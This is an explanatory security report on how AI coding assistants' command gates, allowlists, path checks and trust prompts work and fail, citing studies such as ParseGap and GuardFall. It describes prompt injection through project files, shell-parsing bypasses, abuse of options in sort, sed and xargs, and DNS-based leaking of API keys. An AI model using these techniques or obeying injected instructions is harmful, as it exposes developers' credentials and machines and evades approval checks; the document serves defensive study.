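# Where security defences belong in AI coding assistants: command parsing, allowlists, path resolution and trust prompts

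## What stands between a coding assistant and the developer's machine?

An AI coding assistant is a program in which a language model reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands on the developer's computer, either in a terminal or inside an editor. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google and the editor Cursor. Earlier assistants completed lines of code or answered questions in a chat window, and a person decided what to copy into the project. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, date the current generation, which works directly on files and shells, from 2024. Unless something restrains it, a command started by one of these assistants has all the developer's privileges, which on most machines include access to private keys, cloud credentials and every other project on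 the disk.

The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions and enforces any permissions the product has. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which examines the source code of eleven such products, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Nearly all the safeguards discussed here are in the harness or the operating system beneath it.

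### The route of a command

When a developer clones a stranger's project and opens it in an assistant, the first safeguard is a trust prompt, which the harness shows before the developer makes any request. The prompt asks whether the developer trusts the folder's contents, because the project's own settings can change how the assistant works. Anthropic's documentation describes such a prompt for interactive sessions of Claude Code, along with a separate approval for any MCP servers the project lists. An MCP server is a helper program that gives the assistant extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, and just starting one can run somebody else's code.

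The developer now asks why the login test fails. The harness sends the model this question together with standing instructions, parts of the project and a description of the available tools. The model answers with a request to run a line in the shell, the program that interprets typed command lines and starts other programs:

`grep -rn "login" src && npm test`

The line contains two commands. The first searches the source folder for a word. The second starts the project's tests, but only if the first succeeds.

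The command gate is the part of the harness that decides whether a proposed command runs. It splits the line into separate commands and checks each against its rules. An allowlist names commands that run without asking the user, and a denylist names commands that the harness always refuses. If neither list decides the case, a cautious gate escalates, meaning it withholds automatic approval and passes the decision to the user or another reviewer. If `grep` is on the allowlist and `npm test` is on neither list, the gate should ask about the whole line, and the user sees an approval prompt for this one command. According to Anthropic, a standing approval for a shell command in Claude Code is permanent for that command in that project folder, whereas one for file edits lapses when the session ends.

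Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a broad permission cannot override a narrow prohibition. For developers who use the same harness as a software library, Anthropic lists six steps in order: hooks (small programs that the developer supplies to run before an action), deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules, and a callback in the developer's own code. Because the permission mode comes after the deny and ask rules, those rules still apply in a mode that waives approval.

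Once the answer is "allow", the harness hands the line over for execution. Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, writes the whole arrangement down as a parser, a set of rules and a confinement setting. For a command string *s*, the gate's decision is

δ(*s*) = rules(parse(*s*)), where δ(*s*) is allow, ask or deny.

When the gate allows a command, the system shell receives the raw string *s*, not the parsed version the gate used to decide. The string runs under a confinement setting κ(*s*) that the gate may choose. Li found this design in all eight products in the study. The shell parses the string again, fills in variables and file patterns, and starts the programs, each of which interprets its own arguments. The verdict therefore depends on how the gate parses the string, while the effects depend on how the shell parses it and on the state of the machine at that moment (project files, files elsewhere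 and environment variables).

File edits take a shorter route that doesn't involve a shell. The model names a file and supplies new content, and the harness writes the file itself. The safeguard is the path check, which should find the file's canonical path (its real location once links, relative parts and alternative spellings are resolved) and compare it with the workspace, the project folder where the assistant should be working. A symbolic link complicates this check because it is a file-system entry that points to another file or folder, so a write to the link lands on its target. Anthropic states that Claude Code, in its Manual mode, confines writes to the working directory.

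Both routes may also run on top of a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on what a process can read, write or connect to. The University of Vermont's guidance for its Claude Code users explains that the harness checks permission rules inside its own process before any tool runs, while the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox on shell commands and every process they start. The sandbox does not cover the assistant's built-in tool for reading files. Teaching slides from UT Austin sort the settings into those that control what the assistant can touch and those that control when it must ask, but warn that the products do not fit these categories neatly, since Claude Code's permission rules control both.

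### Why an honest user's command is still untrusted

The developer in the example typed a harmless question, but other text also shaped the command that came back. In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain that the model receives the user's request, the project's files and any live outside data as a single stream of tokens, the small units of text that models process. Nothing in the structure of that stream separates instructions from other material, so a sentence in a README or a file of coding conventions can steer the model as if the user had written it. This is called prompt injection. A neutral remark that some step must come before any other work may be enough, without any malicious code or alarming words.

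Liu and colleagues measured the effect with 314 such texts covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. In each run they placed a poisoned rule file in one of five real codebases, gave Cursor or GitHub Copilot an ordinary coding task and recorded which commands ran. Between 41 and 84 per cent of the attacks succeeded. The products and models date from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to how often today's assistants would comply. But attacks still worked in Li's much smaller trials with two models of late 2026, where text in a README produced the attacker's chosen effect in nine of nine attempts with one model and three of nine with the other.

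Vendors filter the model's input, but attackers can adapt to the filters. Maloyan and Namiot collect published results for six detection systems. The systems' developers reported that fewer than 12 per cent of attacks got through, and for one system fewer than 3 per cent. When researchers tuned the attacks to each detector, between 78 and 93 per cent got through. Better-trained models also lower the rate of successful attacks, but a gate cannot determine from a command line which of the texts in the model's input led to it.

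In the basic case, the attacker controls text or files in a repository but has no access to the machine. Maloyan and Namiot rank attackers by what they can do. The weakest can post issues, propose code changes, write comments and publish web pages. A stronger one can also publish MCP servers and other extensions, and the strongest can intercept or redirect network traffic as well. None of them can alter the assistant's standing instructions or reach the user's machine except through what the assistant exposes. Li is more exact about files, assuming that the attacker controls everything inside the workspace, including symbolic links, local scripts and the metadata of the version-control program Git, and treating programs and settings outside it as trustworthy. Li also excludes attacks that only read files beyond the workspace. This exclusion matters because stolen credentials were among the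 results that Liu and colleagues obtained.

Under these assumptions, a command can be malicious even when the user is honest, because the user did not write it and often has not seen the text that prompted it. The harness has to treat each proposed command as though the attacker had typed it, while still letting through the hundreds of ordinary commands that make the assistant useful. Liu and colleagues found that attacks could succeed even without shell access, by planting harmful calls in source files that the developer would later run in the normal course of work.

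### Built-in and added defences

A developer who wants to stop commands from sending data over the network could add a deny rule for `curl`, a common program for transferring data. Anthropic notes that a deny rule in Claude Code matches the command as written. The rule checks the command as a string, and if the string passes, another component interprets it independently. The rule is an added defence, and its strength depends on whether it covers every way of writing the command and every other program that can open a connection.

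The alternative is to turn on network isolation in the sandbox. The operating system then refuses the connection, whichever program attempts it and however the command is written. This is a built-in defence, meaning that it works through how actions are executed, regardless of the text of the request. Anthropic's documentation on the deny rule recommends the sandbox for enforcement that does not depend on the command's text.

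The label applies to the whole arrangement, and a product can lose it through a configuration detail. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, two vulnerability researchers at Palo Alto Networks, note in their Black Hat slides that allowlisted commands usually run outside the sandbox (Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, in *Bad Vibes*). For those commands, the operating system's limit applies only if the gate has read the string correctly, so the protection is again an added one. Added defences are still useful. They stop a well-meaning model from deleting something by mistake, and they can express rules that an operating system can't, such as a ban on publishing to a project's main branch.

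### Three older yardsticks

All of this is familiar in computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for shared computers, and three of them apply closely to coding assistants.

Least privilege means that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. An assistant that runs with all of its user's permissions holds far more than that. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a way to measure this excess for the rule files that projects supply to assistants. The method runs a coding task in a sandbox with all the permissions that a rule requests, then repeats it in sandboxes that each lack one of them. If the task still succeeds without a permission, the rule requested more than the task needed.

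Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. The split between shell commands and built-in file tools puts this at risk, since a limit on one route does not restrict the other. Actions that happen before the checks are in force also put it at risk. Liu and colleagues cite a flaw in Claude Code that let a poisoned project configuration run code before the trust prompt appeared.

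Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". It favours an allowlist that escalates everything else over a denylist that lets everything else through. One of their reasons is that an error that permits too much can go unnoticed for a long time, because ordinary use seldom involves attempts at improper access.

Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguished protection from features that only prevent mistakes. Many machines of their day had such features, and they thought it wrong to say that those machines offered any security. Approval prompts and denylists may also only prevent mistakes, because a check can work perfectly against a confused model and still fail against a person who is trying to get past it. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege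 had become standard security practice while complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

### What the count of advisories can show

Li gives the broadest figure for how often shell approval has been bypassed. An inventory of public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 contains 171 on such bypasses. Of these, 58 concern ten mainstream products, including Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, and the other 113 concern a single open-source program, OpenClaw. Li counts advisories by identifier, with duplicates removed. An identifier is either a CVE, which is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, or its equivalent in GitHub's own database. Li does not explain further how the search was done or how shell bypasses were distinguished from similar flaws.

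Two thirds of the total thus come from one untypical program, OpenClaw. Barbaste and colleagues include it only as a contrast and describe it as a gateway that connects a personal assistant to more than twenty messaging services. It has no code-editing tool of its own and delegates coding to other assistants. Li counts it because its gate faces the same problem, but the relevant number for the tools that most developers use is 58.

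Even that number reflects the habits of researchers and vendors as well as the quality of the software. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman looked for the same few types of bug in one product after another and had filed more than 81 reports when they stopped counting. These reports led to 18 CVEs, including some reserved but not yet public. The 26 reports of command injection, across sixteen products, led to seven CVEs, while six reports of file-system flaws in Claude Code and six in Codex led to none. They say the larger vendors mostly fixed the bugs quickly but were slow to assign CVE numbers, and some vendors did not consider a flaw severe if it required prompt injection. They conclude that when an assistant has few CVEs, the reason is probably not a lack of vulnerabilities.

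The advisories are evidence that independent teams, writing in different programming languages, keep shipping gates that somebody gets past. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman report that every type of flaw they found turned up in numerous products. The number of advisories is a poor basis for ranking products, since a vendor that publishes everything would come out worst. It also doesn't measure harm, because an advisory records that a bypass was possible, not necessarily that anyone used it.

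### How much the products differ

A user who switches from one assistant to another may lose a layer of defence without noticing. Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eleven systems, mostly releases from July 2026. For Claude Code they used a source snapshot from March 2026, so the current product may differ.

| Product | Checks before an action | Isolation by operating system or container |
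|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Rules, a model-based classifier, user prompts | Optional sandbox |
| Codex CLI | Rules, hooks, a model as approval reviewer | Native sandbox on Linux, macOS and Windows |
| Gemini CLI | Four approval modes, a policy for each mode | Native sandbox or container on the same three systems |
| OpenHands | Several risk analysers, configurable confirmation | Containers or remote workspaces |
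| mini-SWE-agent | Limits on steps, cost and time; optional confirmation | Choice of containers or a sandbox |
| Hermes | Blocked patterns, an optional model reviewer | Depends on where commands run; none locally |
| Mistral Vibe | Rules per tool and pattern, hooks, user prompts | None |
| OpenCode | Rules over parsed commands; most actions in the project allowed by default | None |
| Aider | Optional confirmation | None |
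| OpenClaw | Permission scopes, approval for some actions | None |
| Pi | Trust decision for project settings only | None built in; available as extensions |

Five of the eleven assistants have no isolation of their own, and Hermes has none when it runs commands on the user's own machine. Hermes has roughly 642,000 lines of code and OpenCode is nearly as large, so lack of engineering capacity does not explain this. Hermes's developers focused on scanning for injected text and on a short list of destructive commands that stay blocked even when the user has switched approvals off, while OpenCode's focused on parsing commands. Codex and OpenCode are at opposite ends on fail-safe defaults. OpenCode's default settings permit whatever happens inside the project and ask only about a few exceptions, such as access to folders outside it.

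Pi has no built-in sandbox. Its developers argue in the documentation that a partial one inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". This reasoning is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's distinction between protection and the prevention of mistakes. It is a fair argument against a weak boundary, but users who don't install an extension have no boundary at all, because Pi's tools run with the user's full permissions.

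Such comparisons also become outdated quickly. When OpenCode runs without a user present, for instance, nobody can answer an approval prompt. Barbaste and colleagues found that the July 2026 release rejects every request that needs approval, but Li, who studied a version from November, lists OpenCode as approving them. OpenCode had two permission engines in July, so the two studies may have looked at different code, or the default may have changed between versions.

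## Why do command checkers and shells read the same line differently?

A shell treats a command line as instructions for building a command. Before the main command starts, the shell splits the line into parts, replaces some of them with other text, runs any nested commands and opens files. The command gate parses the line separately and has to decide whether to allow it before any of this happens, based on little more than the text.

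### From a line of text to a running command

Suppose an assistant wants to index a project's documentation and proposes this line:

`echo "Notes for $(date +%Y):" $DOCS/*.md > index.txt`

The command `echo` prints its arguments and is on many allowlists. Assume that the variable DOCS holds the word `docs`, and that the folder of that name contains two files ending in `.md`. The manual for Bash, the usual shell on Linux, sets out the stages of processing in GNU's *Shell Operation* and the order of the replacements in GNU's *Shell Expansions*. The example goes through them like this:

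| Stage | What Bash does with the line |
|---|---|
| Splitting | Cuts it into words and operators: `echo`, the quoted phrase, `$DOCS/*.md`, `>` and `index.txt` |
| Parsing | Recognises one command, `echo`, whose output goes to a file |
| Substitution | Runs the nested command `date +%Y` and puts 2026 in its place; replaces `$DOCS` with `docs` |
| Filename expansion | Replaces `docs/*.md` with `docs/install.md` and `docs/usage.md` |
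| Quote removal | Drops the quotation marks around the phrase |
| Redirection | Creates `index.txt`, or empties it if it already exists |
| Execution | Runs `echo` with three arguments |

A checker that looks only at the first word treats the line as a print command, finds `echo` on the allowlist and approves it. When the line runs, Bash also runs `date`, lists a folder and overwrites `index.txt`. Here that is harmless and probably what the user wanted, but the checker would also have approved the line with a different nested command or target file.

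A better parser could have found the nested command and the redirection, which are in the text, but no parser could have found the value of DOCS or the names of the two files, which depend on the state of the machine. According to GNU, filename expansion is also one of the few replacements that can increase the number of words. A gate therefore can't always determine from the text how many arguments a program will receive or what they are. An attacker who controls the project also chooses the file names that become arguments.

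Quote removal causes a different problem. Bash does it last, so two words that differ only in their quotation marks can end up as the same command name, but a program that compares characters still treats them as different strings.

### Matching the text against patterns

The simplest checkers compare the raw line with regular expressions, which describe permitted or forbidden sequences of characters. Elad Beber, a researcher at the security company Cymulate, recovered a list of these patterns from an early version of Claude Code, using Claude to help deobfuscate the program. Most of the patterns named one command, such as `git status` or `head`, and rejected any line with characters that begin a substitution or a redirection, which avoided having to interpret the shell's harder syntax. A few commands, including `echo`, also had to accept quoted text, where a semicolon or a bracket normally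 has no special meaning to the shell, so their patterns had to imitate Bash's rules for where a quotation starts and ends.

Beber found a way past the quoting (CVE-2025-54795). Claude Code accepted a line as one approved command with a quoted argument, but when the line ran, the quotation ended early and text that had looked quoted ran as a separate command, which the user was never asked to approve. Beber reports that the technique worked with any command on the allowlist, not only `echo`. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025) attributes the flaw to "an error in command parsing" and adds that a reliable attack requires untrusted text in the model's context. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.20 and later forced users off every version before 1.0.24. The advisory does not describe the change to the code.

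Another advisory, for CVE-2025-58764, followed five weeks later. NVD's *CVE-2025-58764 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes the cause in the same words and gives the same effect, that an untrusted command could run without confirmation. OSV's *GHSA-qxfv-fcpc-w36x* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source packages, connects the flaw with `rg`, a file-search program, and credits NVIDIA's AI Red Team with reporting it. Version 1.0.105 fixes the flaw. Neither entry explains the mechanism, so the two flaws may have had different origins in the code. Still, the first fix had not made the checker's parsing reliable for other approved commands.

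### Tokens and syntax trees

A tokeniser imitates the first stage of Bash's processing. It splits the line into words and operators according to the quoting rules, so differently quoted spellings of a name can become the same token, and an operator such as `&&` marks the start of another command. In the example line, a tokenising checker can detect the `>` and the file it points to. But the quoted phrase is a single token, so unless the checker also parses its contents, it treats the nested `date` command as ordinary text.

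A full parser also arranges the tokens in a syntax tree, with a node for every command, substitution and redirection. The gate can then apply its rules to `date` as a separate command. But the tree still contains `$DOCS` rather than its value, `docs`, because parsing doesn't expand variables. The gate must either work out the value itself or treat it as unknown.

According to OpenAI, Codex CLI uses a syntax tree to split a script into separate commands only if the script consists of plain words joined by simple operators. Scripts that contain a variable, an assignment or a file pattern don't qualify, so Codex would not split the example line this way. This makes Codex somewhat less convenient, because many ordinary commands contain one of these.

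Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* describes the parsing behind automatic approval in VS Code as "best-effort" and warns that a command can match a rule and still have unsafe effects.

### How the filters of open-source assistants fared

In June 2026 the security company Adversa AI published *GuardFall*, a survey of eleven open-source agents that run shell commands. Its best-known result is that ten of the eleven left the step from model to shell open to attack. According to Adversa's breakdown, only five of those ten had a filter that the tests got past, though the result is sometimes taken to mean that all ten did.

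Hermes, OpenCode and Goose matched patterns against raw text. OpenCode's filter missed all 16 test cases, Goose's missed 22 of 23, and Hermes's failed on every type of case despite having 30 patterns. OpenCode built a syntax tree but compared patterns with the raw text of each node, so alternative spellings still got through. The tokenising filters in Roo Code and Cline did better. Roo Code's missed 4 of 18 cases. Cline's missed 2 of 13 when the user had set both allow and deny rules, and 8 of 13 with deny rules alone.

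The other five had no such filter. Aider, Plandex and Open Interpreter relied on the user's approval, which a setting could turn off. OpenHands and SWE-agent ran commands in a container by default, and Adversa's attacks on the host succeeded only in a documented local mode that runs commands without the container.

Adversa's cases fell into five types, all known in shell security for decades. The first four exploited quote removal, separators that appear only after variable expansion, nested commands, and encoded text that one program decodes and passes to another to run. The fifth used harmful options of ordinary programs, which even perfect parsing would not prevent, so it belongs in the discussion of allowlists and denylists.

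The researchers called each agent's own matching code directly. Where they found a gap, they also ran the complete product with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model and checked whether a marker file had changed. A gap could be exploited only if the model proposed the harmful command and the user had turned on automatic execution or turned off the container. The model refused to propose the command when asked outright, but did so when the command looked like part of a routine build task.

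The exception was Continue, whose evaluator works in five steps:

1. It splits the line into tokens before comparing anything.
2. It escalates any line that contains a variable expansion.
3. It evaluates nested commands separately, and never gives the whole line a more permissive verdict than the command inside it.
4. It escalates any pipeline that ends in an interpreter, meaning a program such as Python that executes the text it receives.
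5. It refuses commands on a fixed list of destructive forms, whatever the user's settings.

This evaluator automatically approved none of Adversa's 21 bypass cases. Much of that result comes from the second step, which stops a line when its meaning is uncertain. It would stop the harmless example line, which contains a variable, and many other ordinary commands for the same reason. Adversa concedes that the resulting prompts push users towards automatic approval. It also acknowledges two remaining gaps, in nested commands inside quoted arguments and in the less common harmful options. Its description of Continue's design as "sound" is therefore too strong.

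### Comparing the verdict with the effect

Adversa's cases show that particular filters miss known tricks. Li's *ParseGap*, from November 2026, compares a checker's verdict with what the command does when it runs. It covers Roo Code, Cline, Continue, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and Codex CLI. Li gave each test line to the vendor's own unmodified checker and recorded the verdict. Separately, Bash 5.2 ran the same line in a container with no network and a freshly reset project folder. Monitors recorded every program that started and any lasting changes to files in the project and in selected places outside it.

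A reference policy determines which of these effects count as prohibited. In its strictest form it permits 18 programs for inspecting files, six read-only Git commands, and restricted uses of the tools `find` and `sed`. It prohibits every lasting change to a file and the launch of any program not on the list. Let Eff(*s*, σ) stand for everything that happens when Bash runs the string *s* on a machine in state σ, with no sandbox. A gate commits a violation on *s* when

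Eff(*s*, σ) contains a prohibited effect and δ(*s*) = allow.

A strange-looking string that has no effect does not violate the policy, whether or not the checker approves it. Li built 420 combinations of shell grammar and kept the 405 that produced a prohibited effect, so every approval among those 405 is a real error under that policy.

Li then sorts violations by where the gate and the machine diverge. A violation is at the parse boundary when the checker and Bash differ on where a command begins or ends, or on the words in it, and that difference leads to approval. It is at the utility boundary when both identify the same commands and the harm comes from a program's arguments, a variable set on the same line or a redirection. It is at the confinement boundary when the command produces a prohibited effect under the confinement the gate selected, but the user's configured sandbox would have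 prevented it. This can happen in a product where approving a command also switches the sandbox off. One command can cross more than one boundary.

Li traced the failures of the eight products to 17 causes. Seven are parsing disagreements, five concern arguments, variables or redirections, two concern confinement or the classification of dangerous commands, and two are permissive default settings. The remaining cause is a fault in how one product combines its rules.

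### Results on the 405 grammar cases

The table gives the share of the 405 prohibited cases that each checker allowed. The last column gives the share of harmless commands that each checker escalated, from a separate set of 161 that only read files.

| Product | How the checker reads a line | Prohibited cases allowed | Harmless commands escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | Tokens, with some rewriting | 55.8% | 2.5% |
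| Qwen Code | Syntax tree | 54.6% | 1.9% |
| Cline | Patterns and tokens | 44.0% | 0.0% (different rules) |
| Gemini CLI | Syntax tree | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| OpenCode | Syntax tree | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Continue | Hand-written syntax tree | 3.7% | 11.2% |
| Codex CLI | Syntax tree | 3.0% | 23.0% |
| Mistral Vibe | Syntax tree | 1.5% | 17.4% |

Every product that builds a syntax tree, except Qwen Code, had a wrong-approval rate of 4 per cent or less, while the two that don't build one had rates of 44 per cent or more. This is good evidence that a tree helps, but the column also includes wrong approvals that parsing didn't cause. Li notes, for instance, that Roo Code, OpenCode, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code do not guard output redirections, a failure that can occur even when the parser reads the line correctly.

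Caution also accounts for part of the difference. Mistral Vibe and Codex CLI have the lowest error rates but interrupt the user most often over harmless commands. In another test, Gemini CLI approved 39 of 316 commands that were not read-only and OpenCode approved 48, although both seem to avoid this trade-off. Mistral Vibe and Codex approved two each. Cline's perfect score on harmless commands comes from a check that did not apply the same rules and that approved 219 of the 316.

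OpenCode's 3.7 per cent seems to conflict with Adversa's result, in which OpenCode's filter missed all 16 cases. The versions tested were about six months apart, but the difference in rules probably matters more. Under Li's strict policy, a command runs automatically only if it matches an allowlist, so an odd spelling usually fails to match and the gate escalates. With a denylist, the same failure to match lets the command run. Li's figures fit this explanation. On a different set of 968 attack templates, OpenCode allowed 9.3 per cent under the strict policy and 36.4 per cent when it permitted everything not on a denylist.

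One of the parsing faults is in a parser library that more than one of the products uses. For certain input, the library's syntax tree leaves out a command that Bash runs, so the gate never checks that command and even an explicit deny rule doesn't block it. Li reported the fault to the library's maintainers and the affected vendors on 22 November 2026 and is withholding the details for 90 days, until about 20 February 2027. Sharing a parser saves each vendor from writing its own, but one mistake in it can let commands past several products' gates.

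To test whether such failures persist in a complete product, Li had two models, gpt-5.6-luna and deepseek-v4.1-flash, run prepared commands through the real command-line programs. With restrictive rules in force, the prohibited effect occurred in 32 of 33 trials with the first model and 24 of 33 with the second. Gates blocked only one of the prepared commands as written, and they blocked it with both models. In the other eight trials without the prohibited effect, the model either refused to run the command (six trials) or reworded it so that it needed approval (two trials). The trials confirm that the gaps are real, but they don't measure how often a hidden instruction in a project would succeed, because Li told the models directly what to run.

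Li wrote the study alone. It is a preprint, and outsiders cannot yet rerun the parts under embargo. Li also designed ShellPlan, a gate that checks and executes a single parsed version of each command, and it performs best on the same test sets. The grammar cases are constructed combinations, not a sample of real attacks, so 55.8 per cent is not the chance that an attack on Roo Code succeeds. All the tests used Bash on Linux, so they do not cover PowerShell on Windows or the default macOS shell.

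The choice of products also limits the findings. Li left out closed products whose terms forbid automated benchmarking, and the eight tested include neither Claude Code nor Cursor. Two of the eight, Roo Code and Continue, were no longer being developed by the time of the study, so the product with the highest error rate and the one Adversa recommended as a model are both unlikely to be fixed.

### Correct warnings that a later rule cancels

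Qwen Code builds a syntax tree, as Gemini CLI does, yet it allowed more than half of the grammar cases, mainly because of how it handles permissions after parsing. In the version that Li tested, the first permission check correctly recognises a risky construction and returns "ask". A later stage then applies the user's own rules, which can override any result except "deny". If the user has allowed the command that the line appears to run, the rule changes "ask" to "allow" and nothing examines the risky part again. Li has withheld the exact settings and input until Qwen's developers fix the fault.

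According to Li, this fault is why Qwen Code allowed 63.6 per cent of 33 attacks from published advisories and 43.3 per cent of the 968 templates. The paper doesn't break down the 54.6 per cent on grammar cases in the same way, but the same fault is the most likely explanation. Li counts the fault separately from the three boundaries because the gate had the right information but discarded it.

The mistake is easy to make because "ask" can mean two things. A gate may return it because no rule covers the command, and then a user's allow rule is enough to approve it. A gate may also return it because the line contains something that it can't confirm is safe. An allow rule for `echo` isn't enough in that case, since the user who wrote it was thinking of printing text and not of whatever else a line beginning with `echo` might contain. A harness that stores both results as the same word can't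 treat them differently later.

One fix is to apply the stricter result whenever a safety check and a user's rule disagree. The code editor Zed, like Claude Code, gives rules that require confirmation priority over rules that grant approval. According to Zed's *tool permissions*, its built-in security rules apply even when the user has made approval the default.

Continue has a related weakness, in this case by design. Its evaluator separates commands that need permission from commands that it always refuses. In the editor, no setting can turn off the permission requests, but on the command line, an automatic mode skips them and runs the commands. When Adversa AI tried 24 attacks in a live test, Continue blocked or asked permission for all of them in its default mode. In automatic mode, the evaluator classified the attacks the same way, but 18 ran or would have run, and Continue stopped only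 the six on its list of commands to refuse.

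## Why do lists of safe and forbidden commands leave gaps?

Most lists allow or forbid commands by program name, but many programs considered harmless can write files, start other programs or use the network when given certain arguments. A better parser does not fix this, because a command gate can split a line exactly as Bash does, identify every program in it and still approve something harmful.

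### Why a name does not determine an effect

The program `sort` can write to disk and start other programs, although most people would call it read-only because it normally just prints a file's lines in order. It does this through two documented, useful options. One writes the sorted lines to a file. The other names a program for compressing temporary files when the input is too large for memory, and `sort` will start whatever program is named.

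Some programs also read a small language of their own. The text editor `sed` takes its editing instructions as a quoted argument, and one of those instructions runs a shell command. With a general interpreter such as Python, you can tell almost nothing from the name about what a command will do, and an allow rule for `python` with any arguments permits any Python program.

Developers do write such rules. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, examined 2,660 public GitHub projects that contain settings for coding assistants. In 67 of them (2.5 per cent), the settings pre-approved the whole shell or gave broad access to an interpreter, a package runner or a similar program. Skills, which are packaged instructions that an assistant loads for a particular task, can also pre-approve commands. Skills in 101 projects contained similarly broad grants, although in Claude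 Code these lapse at the user's next message. In total, 165 projects (6.2 per cent) had one or both kinds of pre-approval. Kapner and colleagues counted what the files declare and did not test what happens when somebody uses them. Their search also favoured projects that advertise or distribute tools for assistants.

Even specialists can misjudge what a rule permits. The program `find` searches for files, but it can also delete them and start other programs. Kapner and colleagues withdrew 62 findings about broad rules for `find` because, according to Claude Code's documentation, a wildcard rule for `find` does not approve deleting files or starting programs. Their scanner and the separate script that audited it had both made the mistake. Another product might treat the same rule differently.

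Remembered approvals can fail in a similar way. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), OpenClaw responds to "allow always" by storing the location of the approved program. When the approved program only started another one, as `nice` does to give it a lower priority, OpenClaw stored the inner program instead. But it did not recognise BusyBox and Toybox, which are single files containing many standard tools, including a shell, so a user who approved one shell command through BusyBox also approved all later ones. The repaired version looks inside the call when BusyBox acts as a shell and stores no approval for its other uses.

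### Network tools on a default allowlist

Early versions of Claude Code had a built-in list of commands that ran without asking. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, the finder's account of CVE-2025-55284, describes how a security researcher noticed that `whoami` never caused a prompt, searched the product's code for that word and found the list. The researcher then asked Claude which entries an attacker could misuse, and it picked out `ping`, `nslookup`, `host` and `dig`, which test connections and look up internet addresses.

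These commands can leak data even though they aren't designed to send files. To look up an address, the computer sends the name to a server, and a domain's owner can run the server that receives queries about it. A short secret can be sent to that server as part of the name. In the researcher's demonstration, an instruction hidden in a source file led Claude Code to take an API key from the project's settings and send it out this way, without any approval prompt.

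GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". Anthropic received the report on 26 May 2025 and had fixed the flaw by 6 June, in version 1.0.4. The researcher had proposed removing the four tools from the list, but the advisory does not describe what Anthropic changed.

The attack needed two steps, reading a file and looking up a name, and a developer would usually approve either one. A filter that checks commands one at a time has no rule for the combination. Removing the lookup tools from the list blocks this version of the attack, but any other approved program that can contact a server would make it possible again.

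### Filters for dangerous arguments

A vendor can keep a useful program on the allowlist and refuse only its dangerous arguments. Claude Code did this for commands such as `sort`, `sed` and `man`, using one regular expression per command. RyotaK (2026), in *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways*, describes eight ways past these checks, each of which ran a command of the attacker's choice without approval. RyotaK is a security engineer at the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security. The eight share one number, CVE-2025-66032, and have five kinds of cause:

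| Cause | Programs | What the check missed |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten options | `man`, `sort`, `history` | Options that start a helper program or write to a file |
| Another spelling | `git` | Git accepts shortened option names |
| The program's own language | `sed` | An editing instruction that runs a shell command |
| Misplaced words | `xargs`, `rg` | Which words are options, values or the program to run |
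| Shell syntax | `echo` and others | A variable expansion that runs a nested command |

In the first five cases (the top three rows), the check split the command line correctly but did not recognise a dangerous argument. The last case is a parsing fault like those in the previous section. The `rg` case is partly a parsing fault too, because the shell turned what looked like a single search pattern into several words. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) mentions only parsing errors involving word separators and short options. Someone reading only that advisory could conclude that a better parser would have solved the whole problem.

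Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.93 by replacing the lists of forbidden arguments with an allowlist. A command with an option that nobody thought of now triggers an approval prompt, whereas before it ran without one. This change applies Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default to arguments as well as commands, and deals with the forgotten options of `man`, `sort` and `history`.

An allowlist of arguments works less well when the check mistakes one kind of word for another. The program `xargs` runs another program on a list of inputs, and its check allowed only six harmless inner programs. But the check assumed that every `xargs` option is followed by a value. When an option took no value, the check skipped the next word, which was the program that `xargs` ran. An allowlist of arguments therefore has to follow each program's own rules for reading them.

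Besides the later `rg` flaw from the previous section, at least one more flaw involved these programs. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2025-64755* (November 2025) describes an error in parsing `sed` commands that let an attacker write to any file on the machine despite the read-only check.

### Commands that escaped Cursor's allowlist

The shell carries out some commands, called built-ins, itself instead of starting a separate program. One of them, `export`, sets an environment variable, a named value that programs started later can read. *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026), from the security company Pillar Security, explains how Cursor let several built-ins run without approval even when the user's allowlist was empty (CVE-2026-22708).

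Cursor compared each command with the allowlist and also had a server check whether it was an executable program. Shell built-ins are not executable files, and the server marked them as safe. An attacker who could steer the model could therefore change environment variables without the user noticing.

The harm could come later, through a command that the user trusted. For example, Git displays long output using a program named in a variable. If an attacker has changed that variable, an ordinary request to list branches also starts the attacker's program. The user sees a familiar command in the approval prompt, or no prompt if Git is on the allowlist. Lisichkin also found built-ins that could write to a file or run code immediately, without approval.

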